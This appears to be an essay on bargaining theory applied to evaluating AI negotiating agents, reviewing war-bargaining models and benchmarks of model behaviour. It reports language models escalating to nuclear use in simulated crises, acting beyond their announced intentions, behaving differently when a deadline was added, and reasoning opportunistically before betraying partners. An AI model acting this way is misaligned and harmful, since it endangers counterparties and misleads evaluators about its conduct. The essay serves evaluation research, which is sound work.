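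A score can also measure damage to the resource directly. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) studies language-model agents that share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Its "system health" score averages five quantities: how long the resource lasts, how often it survives to the end, how much agents collect, how equally they share it, and how rarely they take more than the resource can sustain. Peaceful overuse would score badly. But the score has no term for conflict, so it wouldn't distinguish agents that held back voluntarily from agents that held back under threat.

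## Crises between armed states, where peace can cost more than war

Unlike the agents in the commons game, which had no way to make agreements, states can negotiate before they fight, and they have good reason to settle because war destroys so much. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders go to war anyway.

### Why a peaceful settlement should exist

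In the dispute over 100 units, any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good for both sides as fighting. The same reasoning applies to any two states that dispute a territory. If A would win a war with probability p, and by fighting A would lose the equivalent of a share c of the territory's value and B a share k, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c to p + k. This range exists whenever fighting causes losses.

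Fearon argued that a state can expect to profit from a war and still do better by settling. State A, for example, does better with 60 units from a settlement than with 50 from a fight. He was replying to the many scholars who had assumed that some wars happen because both sides want them, which would make those wars Pareto-efficient.

The argument rests on three assumptions:

- There is one true probability that A would win, and both states know this even if their own estimates differ.
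- Neither state likes to gamble. Each is at least as happy with half the territory as with an even chance of all or nothing.
- The states can divide the territory finely, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other matters.

States have often found ways to make a prize divisible, as the last assumption requires. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families seem to have avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. The assumption looks weak for something like a throne, and the Franco-Prussian War did grow out of a dispute over which prince would rule Spain. But Fearon suspects that when states can't compromise, domestic politics is usually the obstacle, not the nature of the prize.

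### Secrets that neither side can reveal

Fearon's first explanation for war is that states keep secrets about their strength or willingness to fight, and have reasons to lie about both. If A and B were each certain that they would win the 100 units in a war and lose 10 by fighting it, each would demand at least 90, so no settlement could satisfy both.

Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have offered more in negotiations. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained its plan of attack, that would have helped the Russians defeat it.

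Warnings failed for a similar reason in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders knew that Russia would say this whether or not it meant to fight, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "blustering" from St Petersburg.

Secrets also block some worthwhile sales, but between states they can lead to war.

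### A demand that risks war

Suppose A makes one demand for some of the 100 units, and B must accept it or fight. A still wins a fight with probability 0.6 and loses 10 units by fighting, but it now doesn't know how many units B would lose by fighting. With probability 0.4, B is tough and would lose 10, so it expects 40 − 10 = 30 from a war. With probability 0.6, B is weak and would lose 30, so it expects 40 − 30 = 10.

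If A demands 70, B is left with 30 and accepts whether it is tough or weak, assuming that a state indifferent between settling and fighting settles. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts 10, but a tough B fights, and A then gets 50 on average. A's expected payoff from demanding 90 is therefore 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff | Average total |
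|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0% | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| 90 | 40% | 74 | 18 | 92 |
| 70 if B is tough, 90 if B is weak | 0% | 82 | 18 | 100 |

A does better by demanding 90, although this brings a 40 per cent chance of war and reduces the total by 8. Conflict avoidance, efficiency and fairness all favour demanding 70. That demand is fairer because a weak B gains 20 over fighting, while neither kind of B gains anything if A demands 90. Because A gains from taking the risk, an agent that bargained well for A would cause wars that a less effective agent would avoid.

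Powell (2006) calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side making it. A would stop gambling if war cost it more than 20, or if it thought B was more likely to be tough than weak.

The last row of the table shows what A could achieve if it knew B's cost. A would gain another 8 on average, and B would lose nothing compared with the gamble. But A can't find out B's cost by asking, because a weak B gets 20 more if A believes it is tough, so it would always claim to be tough.

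B could convince A that it is tough only by doing something a weak state would find too damaging to itself. In this example, a tough B has no reason to accept that damage, because it gets 30 whether it settles or fights. Real states sometimes send such signals by mobilising troops or staking their reputation on a threat. Fearon points out that these signals work because they create a real danger of war, so they can increase the risk they were meant to reduce.

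### Promises that states cannot keep

War can also break out when neither side has any secrets. Fearon's second explanation is that one side would later have a reason to break the agreement, and no higher authority can enforce it.

He compares one version of this problem to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose that in the 100-unit dispute, A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, but only 0.45 if B does. A expects 65 from a surprise attack and B expects 45. These add up to 110, so no division of the 100 units gives both sides enough to hold back, though both would prefer the 60–40 split to an ordinary war.

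Fearon doubts that an advantage to striking first often causes war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. More plausibly, it narrows the bargaining range and makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

He thinks shifts in power are more important. Suppose the territory yields 100 units in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war keeps it for both. A is growing stronger and would win with probability 0.3 in the first period but 0.9 in the second. A war costs each side 10 units.

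If B attacks at once, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, the most A can give it in the first period is all 100 units. In the second period, B would expect nothing from a war (0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0), so A would take everything. Waiting therefore gives B at most 100, so it attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it fears a later attack by A.

A expects only 50 from this war. If A instead gave B 65 units in each period, B would still get 130 and A would get 70. But once A was strong, it would have no reason to keep a promise to do this. A might still avoid the war by giving up some of the sources of its future strength.

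The war destroys 20 units, but no peace that the parties can enforce would be a Pareto improvement on it, because every such peace gives B 100 or less. The war is therefore Pareto-efficient among the enforceable outcomes, even though A would much rather have peace.

### Peace that costs more than war

In these examples, only fighting destroys value. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that peace can destroy value too, and that some wars happen because peace would be even more expensive. He describes three ways this can happen:

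- Rivals spend heavily on weapons to deter each other.
- Outside powers impose sanctions, or withhold rewards, for as long as a dispute remains unsettled.
- One side extracts tribute from the other, which then has less reason to produce anything.

*The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes, likewise lists the costs of peace as a cause of war, along with private information, broken promises and prizes that can't be divided.

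Suppose two equally strong states share a territory that yields 100 units in each of ten periods. Together they spend 30 units per period on weapons to deter each other. They could instead fight at the start. The war would destroy 200 units, but the winner would take everything and neither state would need to arm again.

| Outcome | Units lost over ten periods | Each side's average payoff | Enforceable |
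|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmed peace | 0 | 500 | no |
| War, then no arming | 200 | 400 | yes |
| Armed peace | 300 | 350 | yes |

Each side expects 400 from war, so the two would need at least 800 in total from a settlement. Armed peace leaves only 700 to share. The bargaining range is therefore empty, even though fighting is costly and each side knows the other's strength.

Both states would be better off disarming and keeping the peace than arming or fighting. But a state that disarmed could lose everything to one that only pretended to, and either might rearm in secret. Coe therefore agrees with Fearon that secrets and unenforceable promises are the underlying problem. They rule out disarmed peace, and the relative costs of arming and fighting then determine which the states choose.

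Like the attack on a rising power, this war is efficient among the enforceable outcomes. That attack left the rising state worse off, but this war is a Pareto improvement over armed peace, at least on average, because avoiding conflict would leave each side 50 units poorer.

Coe concludes that outsiders who prevent a war by making it more expensive can leave both states worse off. If sanctions raised the cost of this war from 200 to 350, the states would stay at peace, but each would get 350 instead of 400. Outsiders would do more good by making peace cheaper. If inspections allowed the states to halve their spending on weapons, armed peace would cost 150 and each would get 425.

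He applies the idea to three historical cases. In his account, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because of the continuing cost of maintaining the balance of power between the two countries. He attributes the civil conflicts in Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91 to international sanctions, and the American War of Independence to British demands on the colonies and the colonists' fear of more. Explaining why people chose to fight doesn't show that the wars made people better off.

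### Who bears the cost of an "efficient" war

War gives each side an average payoff of 400, but the winner gets 800 and the loser gets nothing, whereas armed peace guarantees both 350. A state that dislikes risk may prefer the guarantee. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its payoff, a certain 350 is worth 18.7 to it, while an even chance of 800 or nothing is worth only 14.1. War is then no longer an improvement over armed peace for either side.

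The case for war also depends on a forecast of how long the rivalry would last. If it would have ended by itself after six periods, armed peace would have cost only 180 units, less than the war. The war also might not end the spending. If the winner had to spend 15 units per period controlling the conquered territory, the war would cost 350 units, and armed peace would be better.

Leaders can also be too quick to decide that an agreement is unenforceable. Calling the war efficient assumes that disarmed peace and anything close to it are impossible. A government that wants to fight has an obvious reason to claim this without trying inspections first.

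The calculation's most serious problem is that it treats each state as a single person. Fearon notes that the leaders who order a war may enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He regards this as an important cause of real wars, though he leaves it out of his theory. Two leaders could therefore both expect to gain from a war that would be a disaster for most of their people.

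People outside the two states have no say either. In the example, war leaves the two states 100 units better off in total than armed peace would. If it also left a neighbouring country 150 units worse off through lost trade and an influx of refugees, the total for all three would fall by 50, and the war wouldn't be a Pareto improvement once the neighbour counted as a party. An AI system that judged outcomes only by the two negotiators' payoffs would miss the neighbour's loss.

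### Occasional wars that sustain peace

A war that benefits nobody once it starts can still be part of an arrangement that benefits both sides. Yared (2010), in *A dynamic theory of war and peace*, models an aggressive country that demands payments from a weaker one. Sometimes the weaker country can't pay, for instance because its government faces strong opposition at home. The aggressor can't tell whether the weaker country is unable to pay or refusing to.

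In a simplified version, the weaker country owes 10 units per period and can pay nine times out of ten. In a war, it loses 40 and the aggressor gains 2. If the aggressor never punished a missed payment, the weaker country would never pay, and the aggressor would do better to fight in every period. If the aggressor instead fights after half of all missed payments, the weaker country loses 20 on average by refusing to pay, so it pays the 10 whenever it can.

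War now breaks out after about one peaceful period in twenty. On average, the weaker country loses roughly 11 units per period, compared with 40 under constant war, and the aggressor gains about 9, compared with 2. But the two countries can't eliminate the remaining wars without also removing the weaker one's reason to pay.

In this version, the weaker country always pays when it can, so the wars punish it only for payments it couldn't make. Both sides could infer this, but if the aggressor therefore forgave every missed payment, the weaker country would start missing payments on purpose.

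In Yared's full model, the aggressor responds to early failures to pay by demanding more, then fights, and may then try peace again. This cycle can continue indefinitely only if both countries are patient, war is very costly and payments are cheap to make. Otherwise the countries eventually enter a permanent war. Yared's example is the tribute that the Barbary States of North Africa demanded from the United States for the safe passage of its ships. The Americans repeatedly missed payments, and the war of 1801–1805 ended with some of their debts forgiven. They then missed more payments, and their victory in a second war in 1815 ended the tribute system.

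The arrangement is efficient only if we take the aggressor's ability to attack as given. The weaker country gets only relief from a threat for its payments, and it would be even better off if somebody disarmed the aggressor. A more modest remedy is a safe Pareto improvement, in which the two countries would keep the same threats and concessions but agree on a punishment less destructive than war.

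### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports how three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, behaved as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Their developers have since released more capable models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

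On each turn, both models announced an intended action, then secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Actions at the nuclear level also had a small chance of accidentally becoming more extreme than the model had chosen.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne classes as tactical nuclear use. Claude did so in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Actual use was slightly less common, because the level also covers two more extreme options in which a state threatens or prepares a strike on cities without carrying it out. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice turned GPT-5.2's less extreme choices into all-out war.

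Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. No model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. When models backed down, they did so only by using less force.

The models' messages had the weakness Fearon described, since anyone could send them, true or not. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but most of its actions at the middle and upper levels of force went beyond its announcements. The opponent stepped back on the next turn after only 27 per cent of the 285 explicit threats.

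Restraint can hurt the side that practises it, as it did GPT-5.2. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. It lost all four such games against the other models, which had learned that they could safely escalate. Similarly, in the dispute over 100 units, A could demand everything if it knew that B would never fight. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

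GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight of those games and won six. Someone who tested it only in open-ended games would have thought it much more peaceful than it was.

### What the crisis scores leave out

Payne's games show that these models would escalate a long way under pressure, but not whether doing so was inefficient. The score recorded only the balance of territory, so one side's gain was always the other's loss. By that measure, every outcome, including all-out nuclear war, was Pareto-efficient.

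Suppose A could either settle for 55 of the 100 units or use nuclear weapons and keep everything that survived, worth 40. The payoffs are (55, 45) for the settlement and (40, 0) for the attack, so both sides would prefer to settle. But A would control all the territory after the attack, so it would score higher by attacking if the score were based on territory. To judge efficiency, a tester would have to measure what each side had left, including its people and cities.

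The rules also favoured escalation, because territory moved towards whichever side chose the more extreme action. Until one side had reached the level of tactical nuclear use, though, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. The instructions made restraint look dangerous as well. In one scenario, allies would reconsider their commitments if a leader appeared weak, and in another, the side that hesitated would face annihilation.

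Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they considered any concession disastrous for their reputation. The rules and instructions offer a simpler explanation, although they don't fully explain why a losing model never tried even a symbolic gesture. States could propose a ceasefire but not a division of the territory, so the models never had the chance to accept or refuse the kind of settlement Fearon's argument is about.

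### Single decisions about nuclear weapons

A larger test in August 2026 found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of conventional or nuclear force.

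No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2 per cent or more of these answers. The share of answers that recommended either threatening to use them or using them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

Part of the gap arises because the two studies count different things. Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games in which either side reached the nuclear level at least once. An average game had about 32 choices, so even an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each choice would lead to nuclear use in nearly half of all games. Payne lists 28 choices at the nuclear level that were followed by another turn, out of roughly 650 choices in total. Choices on the final turns could add at most 42. The nuclear rate was therefore between about 4 and 11 per cent of choices, still well above the rate in the benchmark.

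The rest of the gap may come from the situations the models faced. In Payne's games, a model had to respond to an opponent that was also escalating, sometimes with defeat a turn away. In the benchmark, a model gave a single recommendation, with no opponent and no consequences. But Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike, and this increased nuclear threats and use by at most 8 percentage points. Both studies included GPT-5.2, but they used different versions of Claude and Gemini, so comparisons between the studies are less reliable for those models.

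The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent it recommended a nuclear option sometimes but not always. Averaged across the models, nuclear recommendations also varied by country, from 10 per cent for the United States to 31 per cent for North Korea. Jensen and colleagues caution that some differences between countries may be strategically sensible.

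The benchmark can't measure efficiency or fairness either, because the scenarios have no payoffs and the researchers deliberately set no correct answers. They also didn't collect answers from human experts for comparison. Recommending against escalation avoids conflict in the short term, but it might also invite a larger demand.

A small follow-up added the option "None of the above" and let models describe what they would do instead. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Those 14 arms-control answers all proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original options, "cooperate" and "do not cooperate", didn't allow.

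## Which standard should govern evaluations of AI negotiators

Most tests of AI negotiators end in a grade, unlike the benchmark of nuclear decisions, and the grading rule determines which negotiators look good.

The dispute over 100 units shows how far such rules can disagree. A expects 50 units from a fight and B expects 30. They could instead sign the equal-gains deal (60, 40), the equal-shares deal (50, 50), the wasteful deal (53, 37) or the lopsided deal (95, 5).

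### Five outcomes under three scoring rules

The agreement rate is the simplest rule. It gives all four deals full marks and the fight none.

Liu and colleagues use a more elaborate rule for AgenticPay's retail and rental contracts. A contract is valid if neither side loses by signing it. A valid contract agreed in round t scores:

- score = 0.99^(t − 1) × (20 + 80 × Q)

Q is four times the product of the two sides' gains, each divided by the largest possible total gain. It reaches 1 when the parties achieve that total and split it equally. Every valid contract earns the 20-point bonus. A failed negotiation and an invalid contract both score −15 × (1 − 0.99^19), or about −2.6.

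Suppose the parties settle in round one, and each party's gain is its payoff from the deal minus what it would expect from the fight. The largest possible total gain is then 20. In the wasteful deal, A gains 3 and B gains 7, which are 0.15 and 0.35 of that total. Q is therefore 4 × 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.21, and the score is 20 + 80 × 0.21 = 36.8.

The third rule is the normalised score that Stastny and colleagues used for their separately trained agents. It starts from a set of welfare functions. For each function, the tester calculates:

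- (score of the outcome − score of disagreement) / (best possible score − score of disagreement)

The outcome's normalised score is the highest of these results. If the set contains the utilitarian and egalitarian functions, the wasteful deal scores (90 − 80) / (100 − 80) = 0.5 on the first and 3 / 10 = 0.3 on the second, so its normalised score is 0.5.

| Outcome | Agreement rate | AgenticPay score | Normalised score, both functions | Normalised score, egalitarian only |
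|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-gains deal | 100% | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal-shares deal | 100% | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Wasteful deal | 100% | 37 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Lopsided deal | 100% | −3 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Fight | 0% | −3 | 0 | 0 |

AgenticPay's rule ranks the wasteful deal above the equal-shares deal because both sides gain something from the wasteful deal, even though it destroys 10 units. Under equal shares, A gets exactly what it would expect from fighting, so its gain is zero and so is the product of the two sides' gains. If a tester used raw payoffs instead of gains over fighting, the equal-shares deal's score would rise from 20 to 100 and the lopsided deal's from −3 to 35.

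The lopsided deal and the fight tie because the rule scores all invalid outcomes alike. B's agent therefore loses no points by signing away 25 units when it could have refused. The training reward that led a small Qwen model to sell at a loss had the same gap. AgenticPay does avoid rewarding an agent for winning a contract that the other side should have refused. It also gives each side its own score, and A's score for the lopsided deal is −3 too, even though A gains 45.

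The strangest result in the table is that the lopsided deal gets full marks under the normalised score. Its total of 100 is the best possible under the utilitarian function, and the score disregards how badly it does under the egalitarian one. Stastny and colleagues had a good reason to be so lenient, because they were studying agents that follow different fairness rules, and scoring them by a single rule would have counted one agent's fair play as a failure. This does no harm in their concert game, where either concert leaves both players better off than a mismatch. But the dispute over 100 units includes a deal that is worse for B than disagreement, so a tester should rule out such deals before applying the score.

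*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) is similarly lenient about fairness. In this version of the board game Diplomacy, players earn points by disarming. In one simplified setup, two players border the same neutral province and only one can have it. Giving it to either player leads to an efficient equilibrium, but each player prefers the one in which they get the province. The paper treats the ability to settle on one of these equilibria as a cooperative skill, whichever player benefits.

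The choice of rule has also changed a published ranking, though only between models that were nearly level. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgenticPay's score by 35.6 to 34.8 out of 100, but Claude was ahead on the total gain, the smaller gain and the Nash product. Liu and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 scored higher because it ran out of time less often. When they repeated the test with three random seeds, each model's score varied by about one point, so neither ranking is reliable.

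### When the welfare functions agree

GT-HarmBench, a collection of scenarios about AI risk by Cobben and colleagues, seems to suggest that the choice of welfare function rarely matters. It compares the utilitarian function, the smaller of the two payoffs, and the Nash product, with gains measured from each player's lowest payoff in the game. The three functions gave the same best outcomes in 90 per cent of the 1,535 scenarios and differed only in Chicken.

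The version of Chicken in Clifton's research agenda shows how welfare functions can rank the same outcomes differently. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. The payoffs total 0 whether one or both swerve, so those outcomes tie under the utilitarian function. But when both swerve, the smaller payoff is higher (0 instead of −1), and so is the Nash product measured from −10 (10 × 10 = 100 instead of 11 × 9 = 99).

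A third of Cobben and colleagues' 379 Chicken scenarios had a tie like this, and in another 6.1 per cent the outcome in which only one side gives way had the highest total outright. Chicken resembles a crisis in which each side waits for the other to back down, so the functions disagreed in the kind of situation where a breakdown does the most damage.

The agreement elsewhere is largely due to the choice of games. All of them were symmetric, like the ordinary concert game, in which every impartial function scores the two concerts equally. A tester has to choose between a larger total and a more equal division only in an asymmetric version.

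Cobben and colleagues kept to symmetric games because asymmetric ones mix the basic dilemma with differences in power or information. Symmetry also cuts the number of distinct two-player, two-action games from 144 to 12, few enough to study one by one. They expect their findings to carry over to asymmetric versions of the same dilemmas, which may be true of how often models cooperate but can't be assumed for the 90 per cent figure. Most real negotiations are asymmetric, since one side usually needs the deal more or would do better in a fight.

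GPT-5.1 invented the payoffs, so the researchers checked how much the numbers mattered. They redrew the payoffs 1,000 times while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes. The outcome with the highest total changed in 67 per cent of the draws for Chicken, but never in the other games. No model moved more than two places in the ranking of models. The utilitarian function is therefore probably good enough for comparing models on these games, but it is a weaker guide to whether a particular model behaves well in a game of threats such as Chicken.

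The way a test presents payoffs also affects the results. On average, the 15 models reached an outcome with the highest total payoff in 61 per cent of cases. Adding numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories lowered that rate by 10.6 percentage points on average, and the models more often made the choices that game theory predicts for selfish players. A benchmark that gives its agents a table of utilities may therefore make some of them look more selfish than they would be in an ordinary conversation.

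### The case for putting conflict first

When scoring rules disagree, one answer is to put avoiding conflict first. Clifton argues that the losses from failed bargaining may grow enormously as the parties become more capable. Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, adds that successfully aligning AI systems would not be enough to address this risk. Two systems could each serve their principals faithfully and still fail to agree.

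The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research organisation that published Clifton's agenda, works to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. It believes that some of the largest risks of such suffering come from agents that would cause it deliberately, for example by carrying out a threat, and that designing AI systems to be more cooperative is one of the most promising ways to reduce these risks.

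Average losses support this priority when fights are destructive enough. Suppose one agent always signs the wasteful deal and loses 10 units per dispute, while another signs only efficient deals but ends up in a fight once in every 1,000 disputes. The second agent loses an average of 0.02 units per dispute if a fight destroys 20 units, and 50 if a fight destroys 50,000. The two agents' average losses are equal when a fight destroys 10,000 units.

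A tester could easily run a few hundred ordinary disputes and see no fights from the second agent. A standard that puts avoiding conflict first therefore needs tests designed to provoke a breakdown.

### An agent that accepts everything

One objection is that an agent can pass a test of conflict avoidance by accepting every demand, including the lopsided deal for B.

Defenders of the standard can reply by adding two requirements. The agent must refuse any deal that leaves its principal below the disagreement payoff, and it must be tested against both reasonable and demanding opponents. The table shows what B would receive with three agents. The second opponent knows what B's agent will accept and offers the least it can within that limit, but never less than 5.

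| B's agent | Opponent offers 40 | Opponent offers the least it can | Opponent offers 35 and won't move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts anything | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| Refuses less than 30 | 40 | 30 | 35 |
| Refuses less than 40 | 40 | 40 | 30, after a fight |

The three agents are indistinguishable against the reasonable opponent, but the demanding opponent exposes the one that accepts anything. An agent that refuses offers below 30 meets both requirements, but it gains nothing over a fight when its opponent bargains hard. If B holds out for 40 instead, it avoids that problem but fights an opponent that would have given it 35.

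If the three opponents are equally common, B averages 26.7, 35 and 36.7 with the three agents, so holding out for 40 is narrowly the best. If the opponent that won't move were more than twice as common as each of the others, refusing only offers below 30 would be better. The added requirements therefore rule out surrender but don't determine how firm an agent should be.

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) evaluates agents in a way that accounts for the mix of opponents. Nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and agents following simple rules divided sets of items that each side valued differently. The paper treats the choice of agent as a game. It estimates which agents principals would use in equilibrium, then measures each agent's regret, which is how much a principal could gain by switching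 to the best alternative. In the table above, if the opponents are equally common, the first agent's regret is 10 and the second's is 1.7.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o were the hardest to exploit and combined welfare and fairness best. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the ranking is weak evidence about today's agents. Testing against a stubborn opponent is likely to stay useful for longer, because an agent that does well against flexible partners may never have needed to refuse anything.

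Smithline and colleagues measured fairness by envy, asking whether either side would prefer what the other received. This measure gives another ranking of the deals in the dispute over 100 units. Only the equal-shares deal leaves neither side envious, but AgenticPay's rule gives that deal 20 points out of 100. When the parties value items differently, a division can be free of envy without being equal. If one person wants the book and the other wants the ball, each can take the item they prefer without envying the other.

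Agents that always give way can also encourage conflicts between other agents. Suppose every company's agent swerves in Clifton's version of Chicken. A company could then gain 1 per encounter by deploying a daring agent, one that never swerves. Daring has a higher expected payoff than swerving as long as more than nine agents in ten swerve. If companies kept switching until that advantage disappeared, one agent in ten would dare, and one encounter in a hundred would end in a crash. The swerving agents would all have perfect records on conflict avoidance, even though their predictability gave companies a reason to deploy daring agents.

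Clifton describes a related danger, the commitment race. In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, so both have a reason to do it first. AI systems that can bind themselves to a demand may have the same incentive to commit first. A test of conflict avoidance should therefore cover the demands an agent makes as well as those it accepts. In the lopsided deal, for example, the agent that demanded 95 created most of the danger.

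### Total welfare and the Nash product

The case for total welfare is strongest when the same people negotiate many times. Someone equally likely to be A or B would average 50 from the lopsided deal and 40 from the fight, so before knowing their side, anyone who cared only about the average could approve of agents that signed the deal. The total is also the easiest measure to interpret, since it directly shows how much the negotiators have lost.

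That argument fails if the same people lose every time, which could happen if they always had the weaker agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested this possibility in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, using more than 5,000 games and over 30 models. The agents allocated items, bargained over treaties and chose projects for a shared budget. More capable agents increased the joint gain but also took more from weaker ones. Play shifted from fair to exploitative within the capability range of leading models.

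A tester who tracked only the total would see steady progress in those results. The researchers conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a Pareto improvement. The structure of the negotiation also mattered, since treaty bargaining was more stable than the other two games when the agents differed in ability. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably improve its bargaining, so a user who pays for more reasoning may gain no advantage.

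The Nash product is attractive because no wasteful or one-sided deal can maximise it, and because it doesn't require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. AgenticPay's score is largely a rescaled version of the Nash product.

As a test result, the product of the two agents' gains doesn't show what went wrong. The wasteful deal has a product of 21, but so does a deal that hands out all 100 units and gives A about 68.9 and B about 31.1, because the gains are then 18.9 and 1.1. In the first deal, the agents need to learn to find the missing value, while in the second they have found all of it and B's agent needs to bargain harder. Liu and colleagues describe efficiency and fairness as independent ways to fail, which is a good reason to report them separately.

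The Nash product also rewards the power to do harm. Suppose A acquires a weapon that would reduce B's expected payoff from a fight from 30 to 10, while A's stays at 50. The deal with the highest product is now (70, 30), in which each side gains 20. On AgenticPay's rule, that deal scores 100 and the old equal-gains deal of (60, 40) falls to 80, so a tester would mark down A's agent for failing to use the threat. The egalitarian function has the same problem because it also measures gains from the disagreement payoffs. Where threats are possible, a tester can avoid this by measuring gains from what each side would have had without the threats.

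### The principal's own gain

People who buy a negotiating agent will probably want to know how much it gets for them. A lawyer serves the client and leaves the other side to its own lawyer, and many people would expect the same from an agent. Judging an agent by its principal's gain also gives it a reason to refuse bad deals, as long as losses lower its score. A rule that gives every invalid contract the same score removes that reason.

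Under this standard, the lopsided deal is A's greatest success. The standard can also favour risking war, as when A did better on average by demanding 90 and accepting a 40 per cent chance of a fight. The principal may be content with that gamble, but the opponent and anyone else the fight would harm are not.

An agent's gain also depends on its opponents, so a high average could come from excellent bargaining or from opponents that concede everything. Regret is more informative because it compares agents against the same opponents. Testing each agent in both roles also helps, since a mediocre agent can do well on the stronger side of a dispute.

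Evaluations for individual users still need to measure the principal's gain. Users would struggle to trust an agent that sacrificed their interests to raise the total gain, and they would stop using it. Problems arise when the principal's gain is the only measure, especially if developers then train agents to maximise it.

### Several measures side by side

Any single score omits part of the result, so a tester can publish a profile of several measures instead. It might list losses from bad deals, unnecessary breakdowns, lost value, the division of the gain and the results against demanding opponents. The four measures used for the commons game apply this approach to a group.

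Outcomes alone can still mislead. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents often worked out their partner's preferences early and accurately but made little use of them. They tended to accommodate the other side instead of trading concessions, and opening offers strongly influenced the result. An agent could therefore finish with a respectable contract because its partner happened to be accommodating. In the job and supply negotiations of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the model tested often attributed its own priorities to others. Evaluators can identify which skill an agent lacks by measuring its understanding of its partner and its bargaining separately.

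Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *M3-BENCH*, built a profile that covers the process as well as the outcome. They had 11 models and 50 people play 24 games in which the players' interests partly clash, with and without communication. They used fixed rules to score what each player did, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to score the reasons players gave for their decisions and classify what they said to each other.

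The next table shows three models' scores on the hardest games, which involve hidden information and depend heavily on language.

| Model | Behaviour | Reasoning | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | 79.0 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale | 78.2 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Grok and DeepSeek look almost identical if only their behaviour is measured. But DeepSeek reasoned much better on paper than Grok and communicated much worse, so its developers would have a different problem to fix. The leading models could outperform people on the tasks, but people were much more consistent across the three kinds of evidence.

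Xie and colleagues also found agents that cooperated while reasoning opportunistically. Such an agent might cooperate for several rounds, then exploit its partner's trust. A tester who counted cooperative moves would miss this until the betrayal. Reading the agent's reasons gives an earlier warning, but it isn't conclusive because a model can leave out its real motive. The judge in M3-Bench was also one of the 11 models tested, which might have affected its own scores.

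A profile doesn't settle which agent a buyer should choose, and it lets every developer advertise the measure on which its agent does best. A tester can limit both problems by setting minimum requirements in advance. For example, an agent might have to refuse nearly all losing deals and avoid nearly all unnecessary fights before its other results count. Buyers could then choose among the agents that meet the requirements according to what they care about.

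Setting minimums is better than adding everything up with fixed weights, because a good price can't make up for a catastrophic mistake. But someone still has to decide where to set the minimums, and a strict limit on breakdowns will exclude some agents that would have won more for their principals.

Some results in a profile will also go out of date sooner than others. Liang and Xu count delayed agreements and a concentration of losing contracts among weaker models as two of the broad patterns in their supply-chain experiment, but they treat the exact shares of surplus and the ranking of companies as specific to the models they tested. A buyer should therefore want new results for each new model, even if the list of measures stays the same.

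### What a breakdown costs and whom it harms

When a negotiation fails in a shop or an online market, the parties usually lose only the gain they might have made, so conflict avoidance measures almost nothing there. A tester can let agents walk away freely and concentrate on contracts that lose money, missing terms and the principal's share.

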